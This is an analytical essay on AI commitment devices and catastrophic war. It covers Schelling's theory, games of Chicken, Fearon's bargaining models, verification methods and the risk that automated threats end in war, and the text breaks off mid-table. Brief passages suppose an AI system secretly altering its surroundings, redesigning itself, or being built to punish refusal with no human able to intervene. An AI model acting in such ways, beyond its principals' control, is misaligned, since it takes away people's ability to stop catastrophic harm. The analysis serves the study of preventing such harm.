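# AI commitment devices, existential threats and the risk of catastrophic war

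## Commitment, threats and the case for concern

A commitment device is anything that prevents an actor from departing from an announced course of action or penalizes the actor for doing so. Examples include a contract with a penalty clause, a time lock on a bank vault, and an army burning the bridges behind it. People use these devices to back both promises and threats. A government or an armed group could use an AI system in the same way, by giving software the task of carrying out a threat, making it impossible for anyone to call off, and showing the arrangement to its opponent. Such systems might turn crises into catastrophic wars, but they might also prevent some wars by making threats and promises easier to believe.

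Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his clearest examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Just saying that $16,000 is his limit would not convince the seller, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who sees the bet can either take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling noticed that the seller could get around this by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet.

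*Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine 2024) traces the idea to Schelling's interest in negotiations over foreign aid, many of them among allies. Schelling applied it to military conflict after spending the summer of 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a think tank where American strategists were working on nuclear war.

### The game of Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. A driver who pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window wins, provided that the other driver sees this and can still steer. The example is usually attributed to Schelling, but in *The Strategy of Conflict* his driver speeds up until he cannot stop. Brewminate (2025) credits the discarded steering wheel to Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist of the period.

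Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the game these payoffs, with the row driver's result first:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, but the game doesn't determine which driver does which. In a third, both choose at random. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, swerving is worth -q on average and going straight is worth 1 - 11q. These are equal when q is 0.1, so each driver goes straight one time in ten and they crash one time in a hundred.

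Drivers are more careful when a crash would be worse. If a crash means a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, then by the same calculation each driver goes straight one time in a thousand, and they crash once in a million meetings. Confidence in nuclear deterrence rests partly on this kind of reasoning, which holds only if drivers calculate well and their cars do what they intend.

If one driver throws out the wheel, the other must choose between swerving for -1 and crashing for -10, and so swerves. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, each loses 10, although either would have won against an opponent who could still steer. If a driver expects that both would otherwise swerve, throwing out the wheel raises that driver's expected payoff as long as the chance that the other is doing the same is below one in ten.

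Schelling described the same problem using two people who bargain by post, each able to sign a final offer that binds absolutely. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they hold incompatible commitments, which cannot both be kept, and the sale falls through although both wanted it.

### Making a threat believable

A threat is credible if the target believes the threatener will carry it out when the target refuses the demand. Clifton uses a three-step game to show why credibility is hard to achieve. The threatener makes a demand, the target gives in or refuses, and if the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the punishment. By then, punishing the target would leave the threatener worse off and could no longer change the target's choice, so a threatener who cares only about this one encounter will not do it. The target foresees this and refuses the demand.

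Real actors escape this logic in several ways. Some carry out costly threats to protect a reputation. Others act on anger or a sense of fairness. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. In experiments, people often reject unfair offers at their own expense. A commitment device instead takes the final decision away from the threatener.

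Some threats are credible without a commitment device. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling drew a rough line at the national border, arguing that everyone expects a state to fight for its homeland, but that it has to work to persuade others it would fight abroad. Demand for commitment devices should therefore be highest where the threat is least credible on its own.

A convincing device also has to be rigid. Schelling advised a threatener to leave as little room as possible for discretion, since a target who sees a loophole will expect the threatener to use it. But after the target has refused and before the punishment begins, both parties would usually like to undo the commitment, even if they disagree about how. A machine that acts at once leaves them no time to try.

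A threat can also be meant either to prevent an action, which is deterrence, or to force one, which is compellence. A driver who parks across a road deters others from driving through, because an approaching driver must then decide whether to collide. Forcing the parked car to move is harder, because the approaching driver must make himself unable to avoid hitting it. Compellence therefore often takes the form of pressure that begins at once and continues until the target complies.

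Brinkmanship puts pressure on an opponent through a risk of shared disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling analysed it but invented neither the name nor the practice (Arms Control Wonk, 2017). He compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery as two people roped together move down it. Either may fall despite trying not to, and drag the other down.

He also imagined a machine for the purpose, a small black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance on each spin of setting off total war. Its owner starts the box, proves to the enemy that nobody can stop it, and says that it will run until the enemy meets certain demands. If the enemy holds out, a risk of 1 per cent a week comes to about 41 per cent over a year. Yet in a footnote that anticipates much of the disagreement about AI commitment devices, Schelling suggested that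 the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because an enemy who knows that the owner cannot relent has less reason to wait and see whether the owner will back down.

### Why war is a puzzle

Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Suppose that 100 units are in dispute, that each side has an even chance of winning everything, and that war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side, so both do better under any division that gives each of them more than 40 and less than 60. The width of this bargaining range, 20, equals the combined cost of the war. If war cost each side 50, fighting would be worth nothing to either, and even a very lopsided settlement would be better for both. More destructive wars are therefore harder to explain as the choice of rational leaders.

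Clifton takes the standard answers from a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them. The second is the commitment problem, which arises when a side cannot credibly promise not to exploit a future advantage. The third, a prize that cannot be divided, looks weaker. The political scientist Robert Powell argued that two states could allot such a prize by a lottery weighted by their chances of winning the war, and avoid the costs of fighting. But the loser of the lottery would still have to accept the result, which brings back the commitment problem.

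Each side has a reason to make binding threats because a bargaining range contains many possible settlements and each side prefers a different one. This is again a game of Chicken, but the stake is territory instead of pride. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and both sides would settle for 50. If one side binds itself to accept nothing below 55, the other concedes, because the remaining 45 is better than the 40 it expects from war. If both bind themselves to 55, their demands add up to 110 and they fight.

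### How the question reached AI research

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most of the methods he knew were ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available. He contrasted this with an imaginary culture where everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever makes the first offer wins. The worry about AI is, roughly, that it might move the real world closer to that culture.

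Clifton raised the issue in a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to avoid conflict between advanced AI systems. The agenda lists the ability to make credible commitments first among the features of machine intelligence that could change how powerful actors deal with each other. Clifton also discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's idea of a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself first so that the other must adapt, and asks what would happen if anyone could commit to anything. Laws typically do not let people who make a threat arrange to be imprisoned if they fail to carry it out, but software need not be constrained by any such rule.

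Clifton left open whether transparency between rivals would help. A state that watches its rival closely may spot a doomsday device under construction, but a state also has less reason to bind itself irreversibly if its rival can't see it do so.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system that can bind itself to erase private information is easier to trust than a person, who cannot forget at will. The same ability could support extortion, or coercion that uses AI-controlled weapons to enforce conditions too complicated for a human to enforce reliably.

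Their definition of conflict is very wide. It covers any outcome in which the parties' interests partly clash and one party could do better without another doing worse, including lawsuits and overfished lakes. Catastrophic conflict is a small part of this, and where to set the threshold for it is partly a matter of choice. A workable threshold is violence, including carrying out a threat, that kills millions of people or destroys what a society needs to recover.

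An existential threat, in the strict sense, is a threat to destroy a whole society or humanity. Governments often use the phrase more narrowly, for a danger to the survival of a state, and a state can disappear while most of its people live on. In either sense, bargaining theory covers only conditional threats that somebody makes to get something, which excludes dangers such as asteroids.

### The chain of claims

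The case for concern is a sequence of six claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. AI makes binding threats possible, or much cheaper than before. This is partly a technical matter: whether an outsider can check what a machine will do, and whether its owner truly cannot switch it off or pay somebody to do so. Theory has run ahead of practice here. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents with such powers were not yet widespread.
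2. Actors want them. The best evidence is what states and armed groups have built or refused to build. The Soviet Union, for one, built Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated.
3. Targets believe them. Experiments can test this directly, on people and, with more caution about what the results mean, on language models that play the part of leaders. Belief is not automatic. Clifton notes that machines lack the signals of intention, such as visible anger, that evolution gave to humans.
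4. Some targets refuse anyway, or the device acts by mistake. Bargaining models bear on refusals, because they show when rational players run such risks. For mistakes the relevant evidence is the accident record of automated systems.
5. Execution is catastrophic. That depends on what the machine controls. A ransomware gang with a perfectly credible threat can ruin a company, and only a few actors hold weapons that could ruin a country. Studies of weapons effects and of escalation matter more here than anything about AI.
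6. Nobody can stop it in time. The design of command systems bears on this, and so does the behaviour of the people inside them. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system and trusted it instead.

One weakness of the argument is that it fails if any of these claims is false. But the claims are not independent. Hammond and colleagues observe that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, so whatever makes a target believe the threat also makes a mistake harder to correct. An actor could try to avoid this by hiding an off switch, but would have to keep it secret from the opponent's spies. Once opponents expect hidden switches, even a machine without one makes a less credible threat.

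The first three claims, taken alone, describe deterrence that works. Schelling thought that the more certain it is that refusal will trigger a threat, the less likely anyone is to have to carry it out. The danger therefore depends heavily on how often targets refuse or machines err, and on whether better commitment prevents enough crises to make up for the ones that end badly.

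## How an AI system could bind the actor who uses it

For a commitment device to work, its owner must be unable to back out, and the rival must reliably learn this. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, trace both conditions to Schelling. Software may help stop the owner from backing out, but it makes it harder for the rival to be sure that the owner can't.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how several powerful AI systems, none able to dominate the rest, might make promises and threats that the others believe. Much of the survey concerns hypothetical machines far more capable than people, and she calls her conclusions tentative. She looks for a mechanism that can express many kinds of commitment, works with many AI designs and has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. None of her candidates clearly has all three properties.

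### The mechanisms

The simplest method is to hand the decision to a machine and give up the ability to take it back. Leskelä distinguishes automatic devices, which respond to their surroundings in fixed ways, from strategic delegation, in which a principal (the actor on whose behalf an agent works) appoints an agent whose aims differ from its own. Her example of delegation is a manager whose job is to keep a company in a market regardless of profit, which changes how the company responds to threats from competitors. A military equivalent would be an AI agent trained to punish refusal whatever the consequences. The owner, or any engineer who still has access, can undo the arrangement by retraining the agent or switching it off. Outsiders also have little evidence of what the agent would do. Leskelä suggests training it for a single negotiation in full view of the other side, but carrying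 out the threat would probably take a more capable agent, which would be harder to inspect.

An owner can try to commit to a decision rule by publishing an AI system's code. A rival can then try to work out from the code what the system will do, and programs that read each other's code can make their moves depend on it. But the owner may be running a different program from the published one, or may replace it later. Clifton's agenda describes two robots that play a game by pressing buttons. Each has read the other's code, but neither can be sure that the code's output controls the other's finger. The agenda calls this a "credibility gap" and suggests that physical zero-knowledge proofs, which let an inspector confirm a fact about an object without learning anything else about it, might help to close it.

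A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It can hold money in escrow and release it when specified conditions are met. Schelling's house buyer could use one for his $5,000 bet, and the seller could not then pay a third party to cancel it. Anyone can read the contract and see the deposit. But the contract depends on somebody to report the sale price, and the seller can bribe that person instead. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn about such false inputs in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. They also describe intermediaries who see pending commitments and profit by inserting their own transactions first, and attackers who could jam the network so that a rival's commitment never arrives.

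Most working systems of this sort rely on monitoring and penalties for cheating. Sun and colleagues note that penalties work poorly where a single breach can bring an extreme gain or loss, which is often the case in war. A deposit could make backing down expensive for a ransomware gang, but no deposit is large enough to make a government choose its own destruction over losing the money.

Tamper-resistant hardware could help a rival check that the machine is running the published code. Some secure chips keep a program inside a package built to resist opening and can issue a digitally signed statement identifying that program. The owner can't edit the program, but can cut the power, feed the chip false readings or disconnect it from the weapon. The owner could set the machine to fire when it loses power, so that cutting the power would not cancel the threat, but then an ordinary outage could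 start a war. The rival also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is difficult if the factory is in the threatener's own country.

An AI system might also modify itself so that backing down no longer serves its goals, or so that others can read its intentions. Leskelä speculates that early advanced systems will be poor at commitment and that their successors will redesign themselves to be easier to understand. She points out that even then, a system could have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. A simpler objection for present-day models is that the operator can keep a copy of the old weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and restore them later, and nobody can easily prove that no such copy exists.

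Reputation binds an actor through what it would lose in later dealings if it broke its word. Others need only look at its record, but the actor can still break its word at any time by accepting the loss. Leskelä objects that an agent with long-term plans will keep its word while the stakes are low, whatever it intends to do when they are high. An actor that could wipe out the others would also have few later dealings to protect. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows mathematically that the commitment that would be best if rivals knew it exactly can do badly when they have to infer it from a limited number of observations. For a threat of catastrophe, they may have no relevant observations.

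Leskelä's most speculative proposals rely on third parties. AI systems might jointly build a far more powerful arbitrator to examine each of them and vouch for its intentions. Or they might use chains of trust, in which A trusts B because they share components, B trusts C because they share a history, and A and C deal through B. She admits that the step from this sketch to a practical system looks uncertain.

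Both ideas suit promises better than threats because they need the other side's cooperation, and a target has no reason to help a threatener prove that it is serious. Leskelä compares the threatener to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. She makes an exception for the crudest automatic devices, which suit destructive threats well but may be too simple for a complicated trade agreement.

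### What AI adds to a tripwire

A tripwire detects only one thing, but an AI system might judge whether an army has withdrawn behind a line, whether attacks on a power grid have stopped, or whether a government is honouring a ceasefire. This ability matters most for compellence, where the threatener has to keep checking whether the target is complying.

AI also adds speed, which leaves less time after a refusal for anyone to call the punishment off.

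A machine can also act when its principal is dead or cut off. An attacker who hopes to kill the enemy's leaders before they can order retaliation gains less if the order doesn't depend on them. The Soviet Perimeter system served this purpose without machine learning. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the system checked for a link to the leadership and passed on launch authority if there was none. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that, in most accounts, this authority went to local commanders, although experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. On those accounts people stayed in the chain of command, but AI could replace the local commanders too.

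Horowitz expects states to take fewer such risks when they are more confident that they could strike back after an attack. Demand should therefore be greatest among governments that fear losing their weapons or their leaders in a first strike.

However, complicated conditions require judgement, which a commitment device is supposed to remove. A target knows what will set off a tripwire, but may hope to deceive a model that weighs evidence of compliance. The owner can't be sure how the model will behave either. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train an AI detector of missile launches on simulated data, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks.

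### Does automation make a threat credible?

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, describes a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Such a threat is ordinarily not credible, partly because carrying it out would invite Russia's own destruction. The article argues that computer-based automation might make the threat more believable, then reports an original survey experiment.

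The argument depends on the target knowing about the machine, because a hidden device deters nobody. Leskelä finds it inexplicable that the Soviet Union told outsiders so little about its own device.

An actor that discloses such a system must also convince its adversary that the system is live and has no override. An opposing army can see that a bridge has burned, but live software looks the same from outside as software that is in test mode or waiting for a human to confirm. Inspectors could check the setting, but the owner could change it after they leave. Proving that there is no override is even harder, because the inspectors would have to examine every connection into the system.

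Inspection also creates a problem peculiar to threats. An enemy who learns exactly what triggers the machine and how it is wired also learns how to fool or disable it. The threatener may therefore have to choose between letting the target verify the device and keeping the target from defeating it.

### When the other side sees imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller built a game much like his example. In plain labels, a leader makes a hard or a soft move and a follower then yields or holds out. The payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

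| | Follower yields | Follower holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays hard | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays soft | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the move perfectly, the leader should play hard. The follower then yields, because it gets 2.40 by yielding and only 0.80 by holding out, and the leader gets 4.80. If the leader played soft, the follower would hold out and the leader would get only 3.20.

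Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower who is certain that the leader has played hard will treat any report of a soft move as an error and yield anyway. But a leader who expects the follower to yield regardless of the report would rather play soft and collect 6.40. So the follower can't be certain of a hard move. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomizes, the leader plays soft and the follower holds out, as if the follower had seen nothing. This is true however small the error rate, as long as it isn't zero.

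The same reasoning applies to a doomsday machine. If the target is certain that the machine is on, it will dismiss any sign that the machine is off. The owner could then secretly switch the machine off, keeping the benefit of the threat while avoiding the risk of an accident. A target who understands this has reason to doubt that the machine is on.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ruling out equilibria in which players randomize. With a 1 per cent error rate, Huck and Müller's game has another equilibrium, in which the leader plays hard 99 per cent of the time and the follower yields to every report of a hard move and to about half the reports of a soft one. The leader averages about 4.78, nearly the full 4.80. With a 10 per cent error rate, the leader averages 4.60. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger extended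 the analysis to more players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996) and found that, except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation approximately survives small amounts of noise.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) studies two firms that choose how much to produce, where the second firm observes the first firm's output with at most a small error. The first firm then keeps almost all of the advantage of moving first in every sequential equilibrium, meaning one in which players also respond sensibly to events they didn't expect. In Bagwell's model, by contrast, any report can follow any move. A machine that is either live or a dummy looks more like Bagwell's case, because mistaking one for the other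 is not a small error.

The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking leaves the players no better off than if the follower couldn't look at all. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, and the leader can exploit that. The result weakens if players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy.

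Huck and Müller tried the game on students at Humboldt University, with 20 leaders in each condition and five rounds against changing opponents. With a 1 per cent error rate, the number of leaders who played hard rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With a 10 per cent error rate, it rose from 7 to 14. Experienced players behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would expect than as Bagwell would. But the players learned the true move after every round, and a government facing a doomsday machine would have no such practice, so the first-round figure of 7 out of 20 may be the better guide to a crisis.

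### Predicting a neural network

In these models the follower knows what each report would mean and how often it is wrong. Someone inspecting a neural network may not know what to look for. Leskelä observes that nobody could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action, and that the wiring of a nematode worm's 302 neurons is still mostly unexplained. Tests show how a network responds to situations the testers thought of, but a threat of war concerns a situation that may never have occurred before.

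A designer might put the commitment in a small, separate module that outsiders can understand. Leskelä doubts this would be enough, because the rest of the agent could still use a trustworthy module in underhand ways.

Sun and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that let an outsider check a computation without rerunning it. In 2023 such methods could handle a network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, though running it took 10 to 20 times longer. A proof of this kind can establish which network produced an output, but it can't show a rival what the same network would do in a crisis.

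### Irreversible and believed

An AI commitment is irreversible only if the owner cannot stop the machine, replace it or feed it false information, and neither side can bribe or order someone else to do so. To believe the commitment, the target must learn of it before choosing, be able to easily check that the announced program is running and controls the weapon, and be able to predict what the program will do after a refusal. The inspection must not give the target a way to disable the machine.

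A deposit in a smart contract with a simple digital condition comes closest to meeting these requirements. A system with nuclear weapons and discretion over complicated demands is far from meeting them, because its behaviour would be hard to predict, its owner would be reluctant to let an enemy inspect it, and the government that built it could probably still interfere with it.

Yet a threat can work without being fully believed if the threatened loss is large enough. Suppose a target would lose 1 by giving in and 1,000 if punished for refusing. If it cares only about this encounter, it should give in once it puts the chance of punishment above 0.1 per cent. Clifton's agenda makes the related point that when the stakes are high enough, players still face a game of Chicken even if they are unsure who has a commitment device. A machine that the target only half believes in could therefore win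 concessions. But the target might also refuse, either because it thinks the threat is a bluff or because it expects one concession to lead to further demands.

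## How binding threats can lead to war

In the game of Chicken described earlier, a driver loses 1 by swerving alone and 10 in a crash, and the drivers crash once in a hundred games when both choose at random. In the simplest model, a better way of throwing out the steering wheel doesn't raise that rate, though it seems as if it should. The reason helps to show which circumstances are dangerous.

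### Stronger devices in Chicken

Each driver decides, at the same moment as the other, whether to try to bind himself to going straight. An attempt works with probability q and otherwise has no effect. Both drivers then see the results. If only one attempt works, the other driver swerves. If neither works, both swerve. If both work, the drivers crash.

The other driver ends up committed with probability s, which is the chance that he tries multiplied by q. A driver who doesn't try loses 1 with probability s, so he expects -s. A driver whose attempt works gets 1 with probability 1 - s and -10 with probability s, so he expects 1 - 11s. The advantage of a working commitment is therefore 1 - 10s. A failed attempt doesn't change a driver's result, so trying raises his expected result when s is below 0.1 and lowers it when s is above 0.1.

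If q is below 0.1, s can never reach 0.1. Both drivers always try, and they crash with probability q². If q is above 0.1, always trying would be too dangerous for both. In the symmetric equilibrium each driver tries with probability 1/(10q), which keeps s at exactly 0.1 and the crash rate at 1 per cent. With q at 0.2 each tries half the time, and with a perfect device each tries one time in ten. (In other equilibria one driver always tries and the other never does, and nobody crashes.)

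Once devices work more than a tenth of the time, making them more reliable does not make this game more dangerous, because each driver's fear of the other's device holds the crash rate down. That fear depends on how much a driver gains by being the only one committed (here 1, compared with both swerving) and how much he loses by clashing with a committed opponent instead of yielding (here 9). The chance that each driver commits himself settles at gain/(gain + loss), or one in ten, so the crash rate is the square of that, or one in a hundred.

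### Choosing how much to demand

In Chicken, the prize is fixed in advance, but a state that binds itself also chooses what to demand. Take the earlier example of a territory worth 100, where war is worth 40 to each side and both would otherwise settle for 50. If each side can bind itself to a demand of 51, a side that succeeds gains 1, while a side that ends up in a clash loses 9, because it gets 40 from war when yielding would have given it 49. These are the same stakes as in Chicken. A demand of 59 gains 9 if it succeeds and leaves the other side with 41, only 1 more than it expects from war. A side facing such a demand therefore loses little by having bound itself too.

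The table shows the chance of war in the symmetric equilibrium when devices are reliable enough not to limit that chance. In the right-hand column, each side loses 50 from war instead of 10, so fighting has a payoff of zero.

| Demand each side can bind itself to | War is worth 40 to each | War is worth 0 to each |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1% | 0.04% |
| 55 | 25% | 1% |
| 59 | 81% | 3.2% |

More destructive wars are again less likely, but ambitious demands cancel much of this effect. At a demand of 60, yielding is no better than fighting, so the risk of a clash deters neither side. Both always try to commit, and war follows whenever both succeed, which happens with probability q². A stronger device therefore makes war more likely in this case, raising the chance from 25 per cent when q is 0.5 to 81 per cent when q is 0.9.

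The economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached this result in 2008 for bargainers who can bind themselves at a small cost. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, they found that it may be unavoidable for both sides to attempt incompatible commitments if they can do so only before negotiations start and the attempts might fail. Each side gambles on being the only one to succeed. If attempts never fail, neither side gains by paying to bind itself against an opponent who is certain to be committed. One side may then peacefully take everything, although an outcome with a high chance of conflict is also possible.

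The two sides could instead both bind themselves to 50. If binding is free, this is stable as long as q, the chance that a device works, is above 0.5. A side that raises its demand to 60 gets 60 if the other's device fails and 40 if it works, which averages less than 50. With less reliable devices, raising the demand averages more than 50, and no pair of compatible demands is stable. A small cost of binding also makes the 50-50 outcome unstable. A side that would get 50 anyway saves money by not binding itself, and its rival can then bind itself to 60.

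Vincent Crawford's 1982 model has a similar feature. Two bargainers state their demands, and if these clash, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. According to Dutta's (2011) summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, disagreement can occur, and when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some chance of it. Bargainers make bold demands because their rivals will probably back down, but occasionally both sides would lose too much by doing so. The danger fades when commitments hardly ever hold. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that outcomes then approach a standard compromise.

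A moderate settlement is harder to sustain when more parties are involved. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when everyone must agree, a wasteful equilibrium always exists. Efficient equilibria also exist, but only if there are few parties and their commitments are likely enough to hold. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient. A crisis in which any one state can start a war looks more like the case where everyone must agree.

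These models treat a clash between commitments as final. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments instead wear off at random, and a bargainer who is free again can make a new one. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other's commitment to wear off. Waiting is much better than an immediate war, but it prolongs the crisis and leaves more time for accidents.

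There is some evidence that people avoid the worst of this. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of players divided 12 euros, with one proposing a split and the other accepting or refusing it. If they disagreed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, both could first bind themselves, at the same time and irrevocably, to a minimum share. Theory suggested that the proposer would not commit and the responder would commit to 10 euros. In practice, both tended to commit to about half, and in late rounds they lost almost nothing to disagreement, while refusals remained common in the version without commitments. The commitments were free and could not fail, and under those conditions an even split is also stable in the territory example. The players also had several rounds to learn, an obvious focal point at six euros each, and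 very little at stake.

### Commitments that cross in time

If drivers in a game of Chicken can watch each other, one may see the other throw out their steering wheel in time to keep their own and swerve. Clifton left open whether such visibility helps overall. A small change to the Chicken model suggests that, as visibility improves, crashes can become more likely before they become less likely.

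This case assumes that devices always work. When both drivers try to use one, there is a probability u that they act too close together for either to notice, and they crash. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be first, and the second driver gives up his attempt and swerves. A driver who tries gets 1 - 10us more on average than one who doesn't, where s is the chance that his opponent tries. So s rises to 1/(10u), or to 1 if u is below 0.1.

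When neither player can see anything, u is 1 and they crash in 1 per cent of games, as before. If they would notice half of all double attempts, each player tries twice as often and the crash rate doubles to 2 per cent. If they would notice nine in ten, both always try and they crash in 10 per cent of games. The rate falls below the original 1 per cent only when fewer than one in a hundred double attempts goes unnoticed. Seeing the opponent makes each attempt safer for the player making it, which encourages more attempts.

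For AI commitment devices, u depends on how quickly a side can bind itself compared with how quickly its rival can find out. A government might activate a program in a second, while its rival could need weeks to work out what the program does and whether it is running. Unless the two sides announce their plans well beforehand, each could easily commit during a crisis before learning that the other has done the same.

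### A threat worth making, and carried out one time in five

The models so far need two committed sides. One is enough if the threatener doesn't know how much its demand would hurt the target.

Suppose the target would lose between 0 and 10 by yielding, with every value equally likely. The target knows the amount, but the threatener doesn't. The threatener sets up a machine that will punish refusal with a loss of 8, and the target fully believes that it will. The target yields if it would lose less than 8 by doing so, and otherwise refuses and takes the punishment. There is therefore a 20 per cent chance that it refuses.

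The threatener gains 1 if the target complies and loses K if the machine carries out the punishment. On average it gets 0.8 - 0.2K, so the threat is profitable whenever K is below 4. The machine carries out the punishment in one case in five, even though neither side has made a mistake or misread the other. If K is 3, the threatener expects to gain 0.2 while the target loses 4.8 on average. Without the machine, the threat would not have been credible and neither side would have lost anything.

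A harsher punishment makes refusal less likely. If the punishment does the target harm P, with P below 10, the target refuses with probability (10 - P)/10, and the threat is worth making if K is below P/(10 - P). Raising P from 8 to 9 halves the refusal rate, but it also makes the threat worthwhile for any threatener with a K below 9, up from 4. Each threat is then less likely to end in punishment, but more actors find threats attractive, so the total number of punishments could rise or fall. If P is 10 or more, no target in this example refuses. That may be why the most terrible threats can look the safest, although their K is usually very large.

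The threatener could avoid all the punishments by threatening only targets that would yield. But it can't identify them by asking, because a target that would lose 3 by yielding has an incentive to claim that it would lose 9. This problem is central to the account of private information in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Many historians say that German leaders in 1914 misjudged whether Britain and Russia would fight. Fearon argues that they couldn't find out by asking because states gain by exaggerating their willingness to fight, and sometimes by hiding it, so their statements aren't very credible. Lack of information alone doesn't explain a war, since both sides would benefit from sharing what they know. The explanation must also include something that stops them from sharing it credibly.

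In Fearon's formal model, one state seizes part of what is in dispute, and the other must accept this or go to war. With no private information, the first state takes exactly as much as the other will tolerate, and there is no war. When the first state is unsure of the other's costs of fighting, seizing more gains it more if the other accepts but raises the risk of war. Fearon shows that, under broad conditions, the first state does best by seizing enough to risk war, unless its own costs of fighting are too high.

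In the example of the territory worth 100, suppose the chances of victory are still even but the second state's cost of war could be anywhere from 0 to 40. If war would cost the first state 10, its best demand is 65, which leads to war 37.5 per cent of the time. If war would cost it 30, its best demand is 55, and the risk falls to 12.5 per cent. At a cost of 40 or more, it demands 50, which the second state always accepts. A commitment device matters because it replaces haggling with a single, final demand. A state that had not bound itself could respond to a refusal by asking for less.

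*War Is in the Error Term* concludes from Fearon's argument that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example of the threatening machine, an observer who knew everything except how much the target would lose by yielding could predict that one in five threats would end badly, but not which ones.

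### Overconfidence

Fearon also considers the case where each side is too sure of victory. Two states dispute $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, each values war at $80 and refuses to accept less, so no division satisfies them both. More generally, no bargain is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.4.

Fearon doubts that this is a separate cause of war between fully rational states. Two rational agents with identical information should form the same estimate, so if they disagree, either one knows something the other doesn't or somebody has reasoned badly about a complicated question. Such mistakes seem common enough to matter, but disagreement is a weaker explanation for very destructive wars. If war would cost each side half of what is at stake, both would prefer to fight only if their estimates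 of their own chances of winning added up to more than 2, which is impossible. Overconfidence about winning can explain such a war only if somebody also misjudges its costs.

A government can also be overconfident about commitment itself, believing that its own device is advanced and its rival's is a crude bluff. In the earlier game of Chicken, suppose the devices work 90 per cent of the time, but each driver thinks the other's works less than 10 per cent of the time. Both always try to commit, and they crash in 81 per cent of games, even if neither thinks a crash would be mild. Making the crash worse does help, because the drivers must then make a more extreme error before trying looks worthwhile. With a loss of 1,000, each would have to put the chance that the other is committed below one in a thousand.

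### False alarms

A machine can also punish a target that has complied, because it misreads a sensor or misjudges the evidence. This risk makes targets less willing to comply, since complying no longer guarantees safety.

If the punishment is again 8 but the machine wrongly punishes a fraction e of the targets that yield, a target that yields loses an extra 8e on average. It therefore yields only if it would lose less than 8 - 8e from the concession itself. The results below assume that the threatener keeps the concession even when the machine punishes by mistake.

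| Error rate when the target complies | Target refuses | Machine punishes | Threat pays if K is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| 1% | 20.8% | 21.6% | 3.7 |
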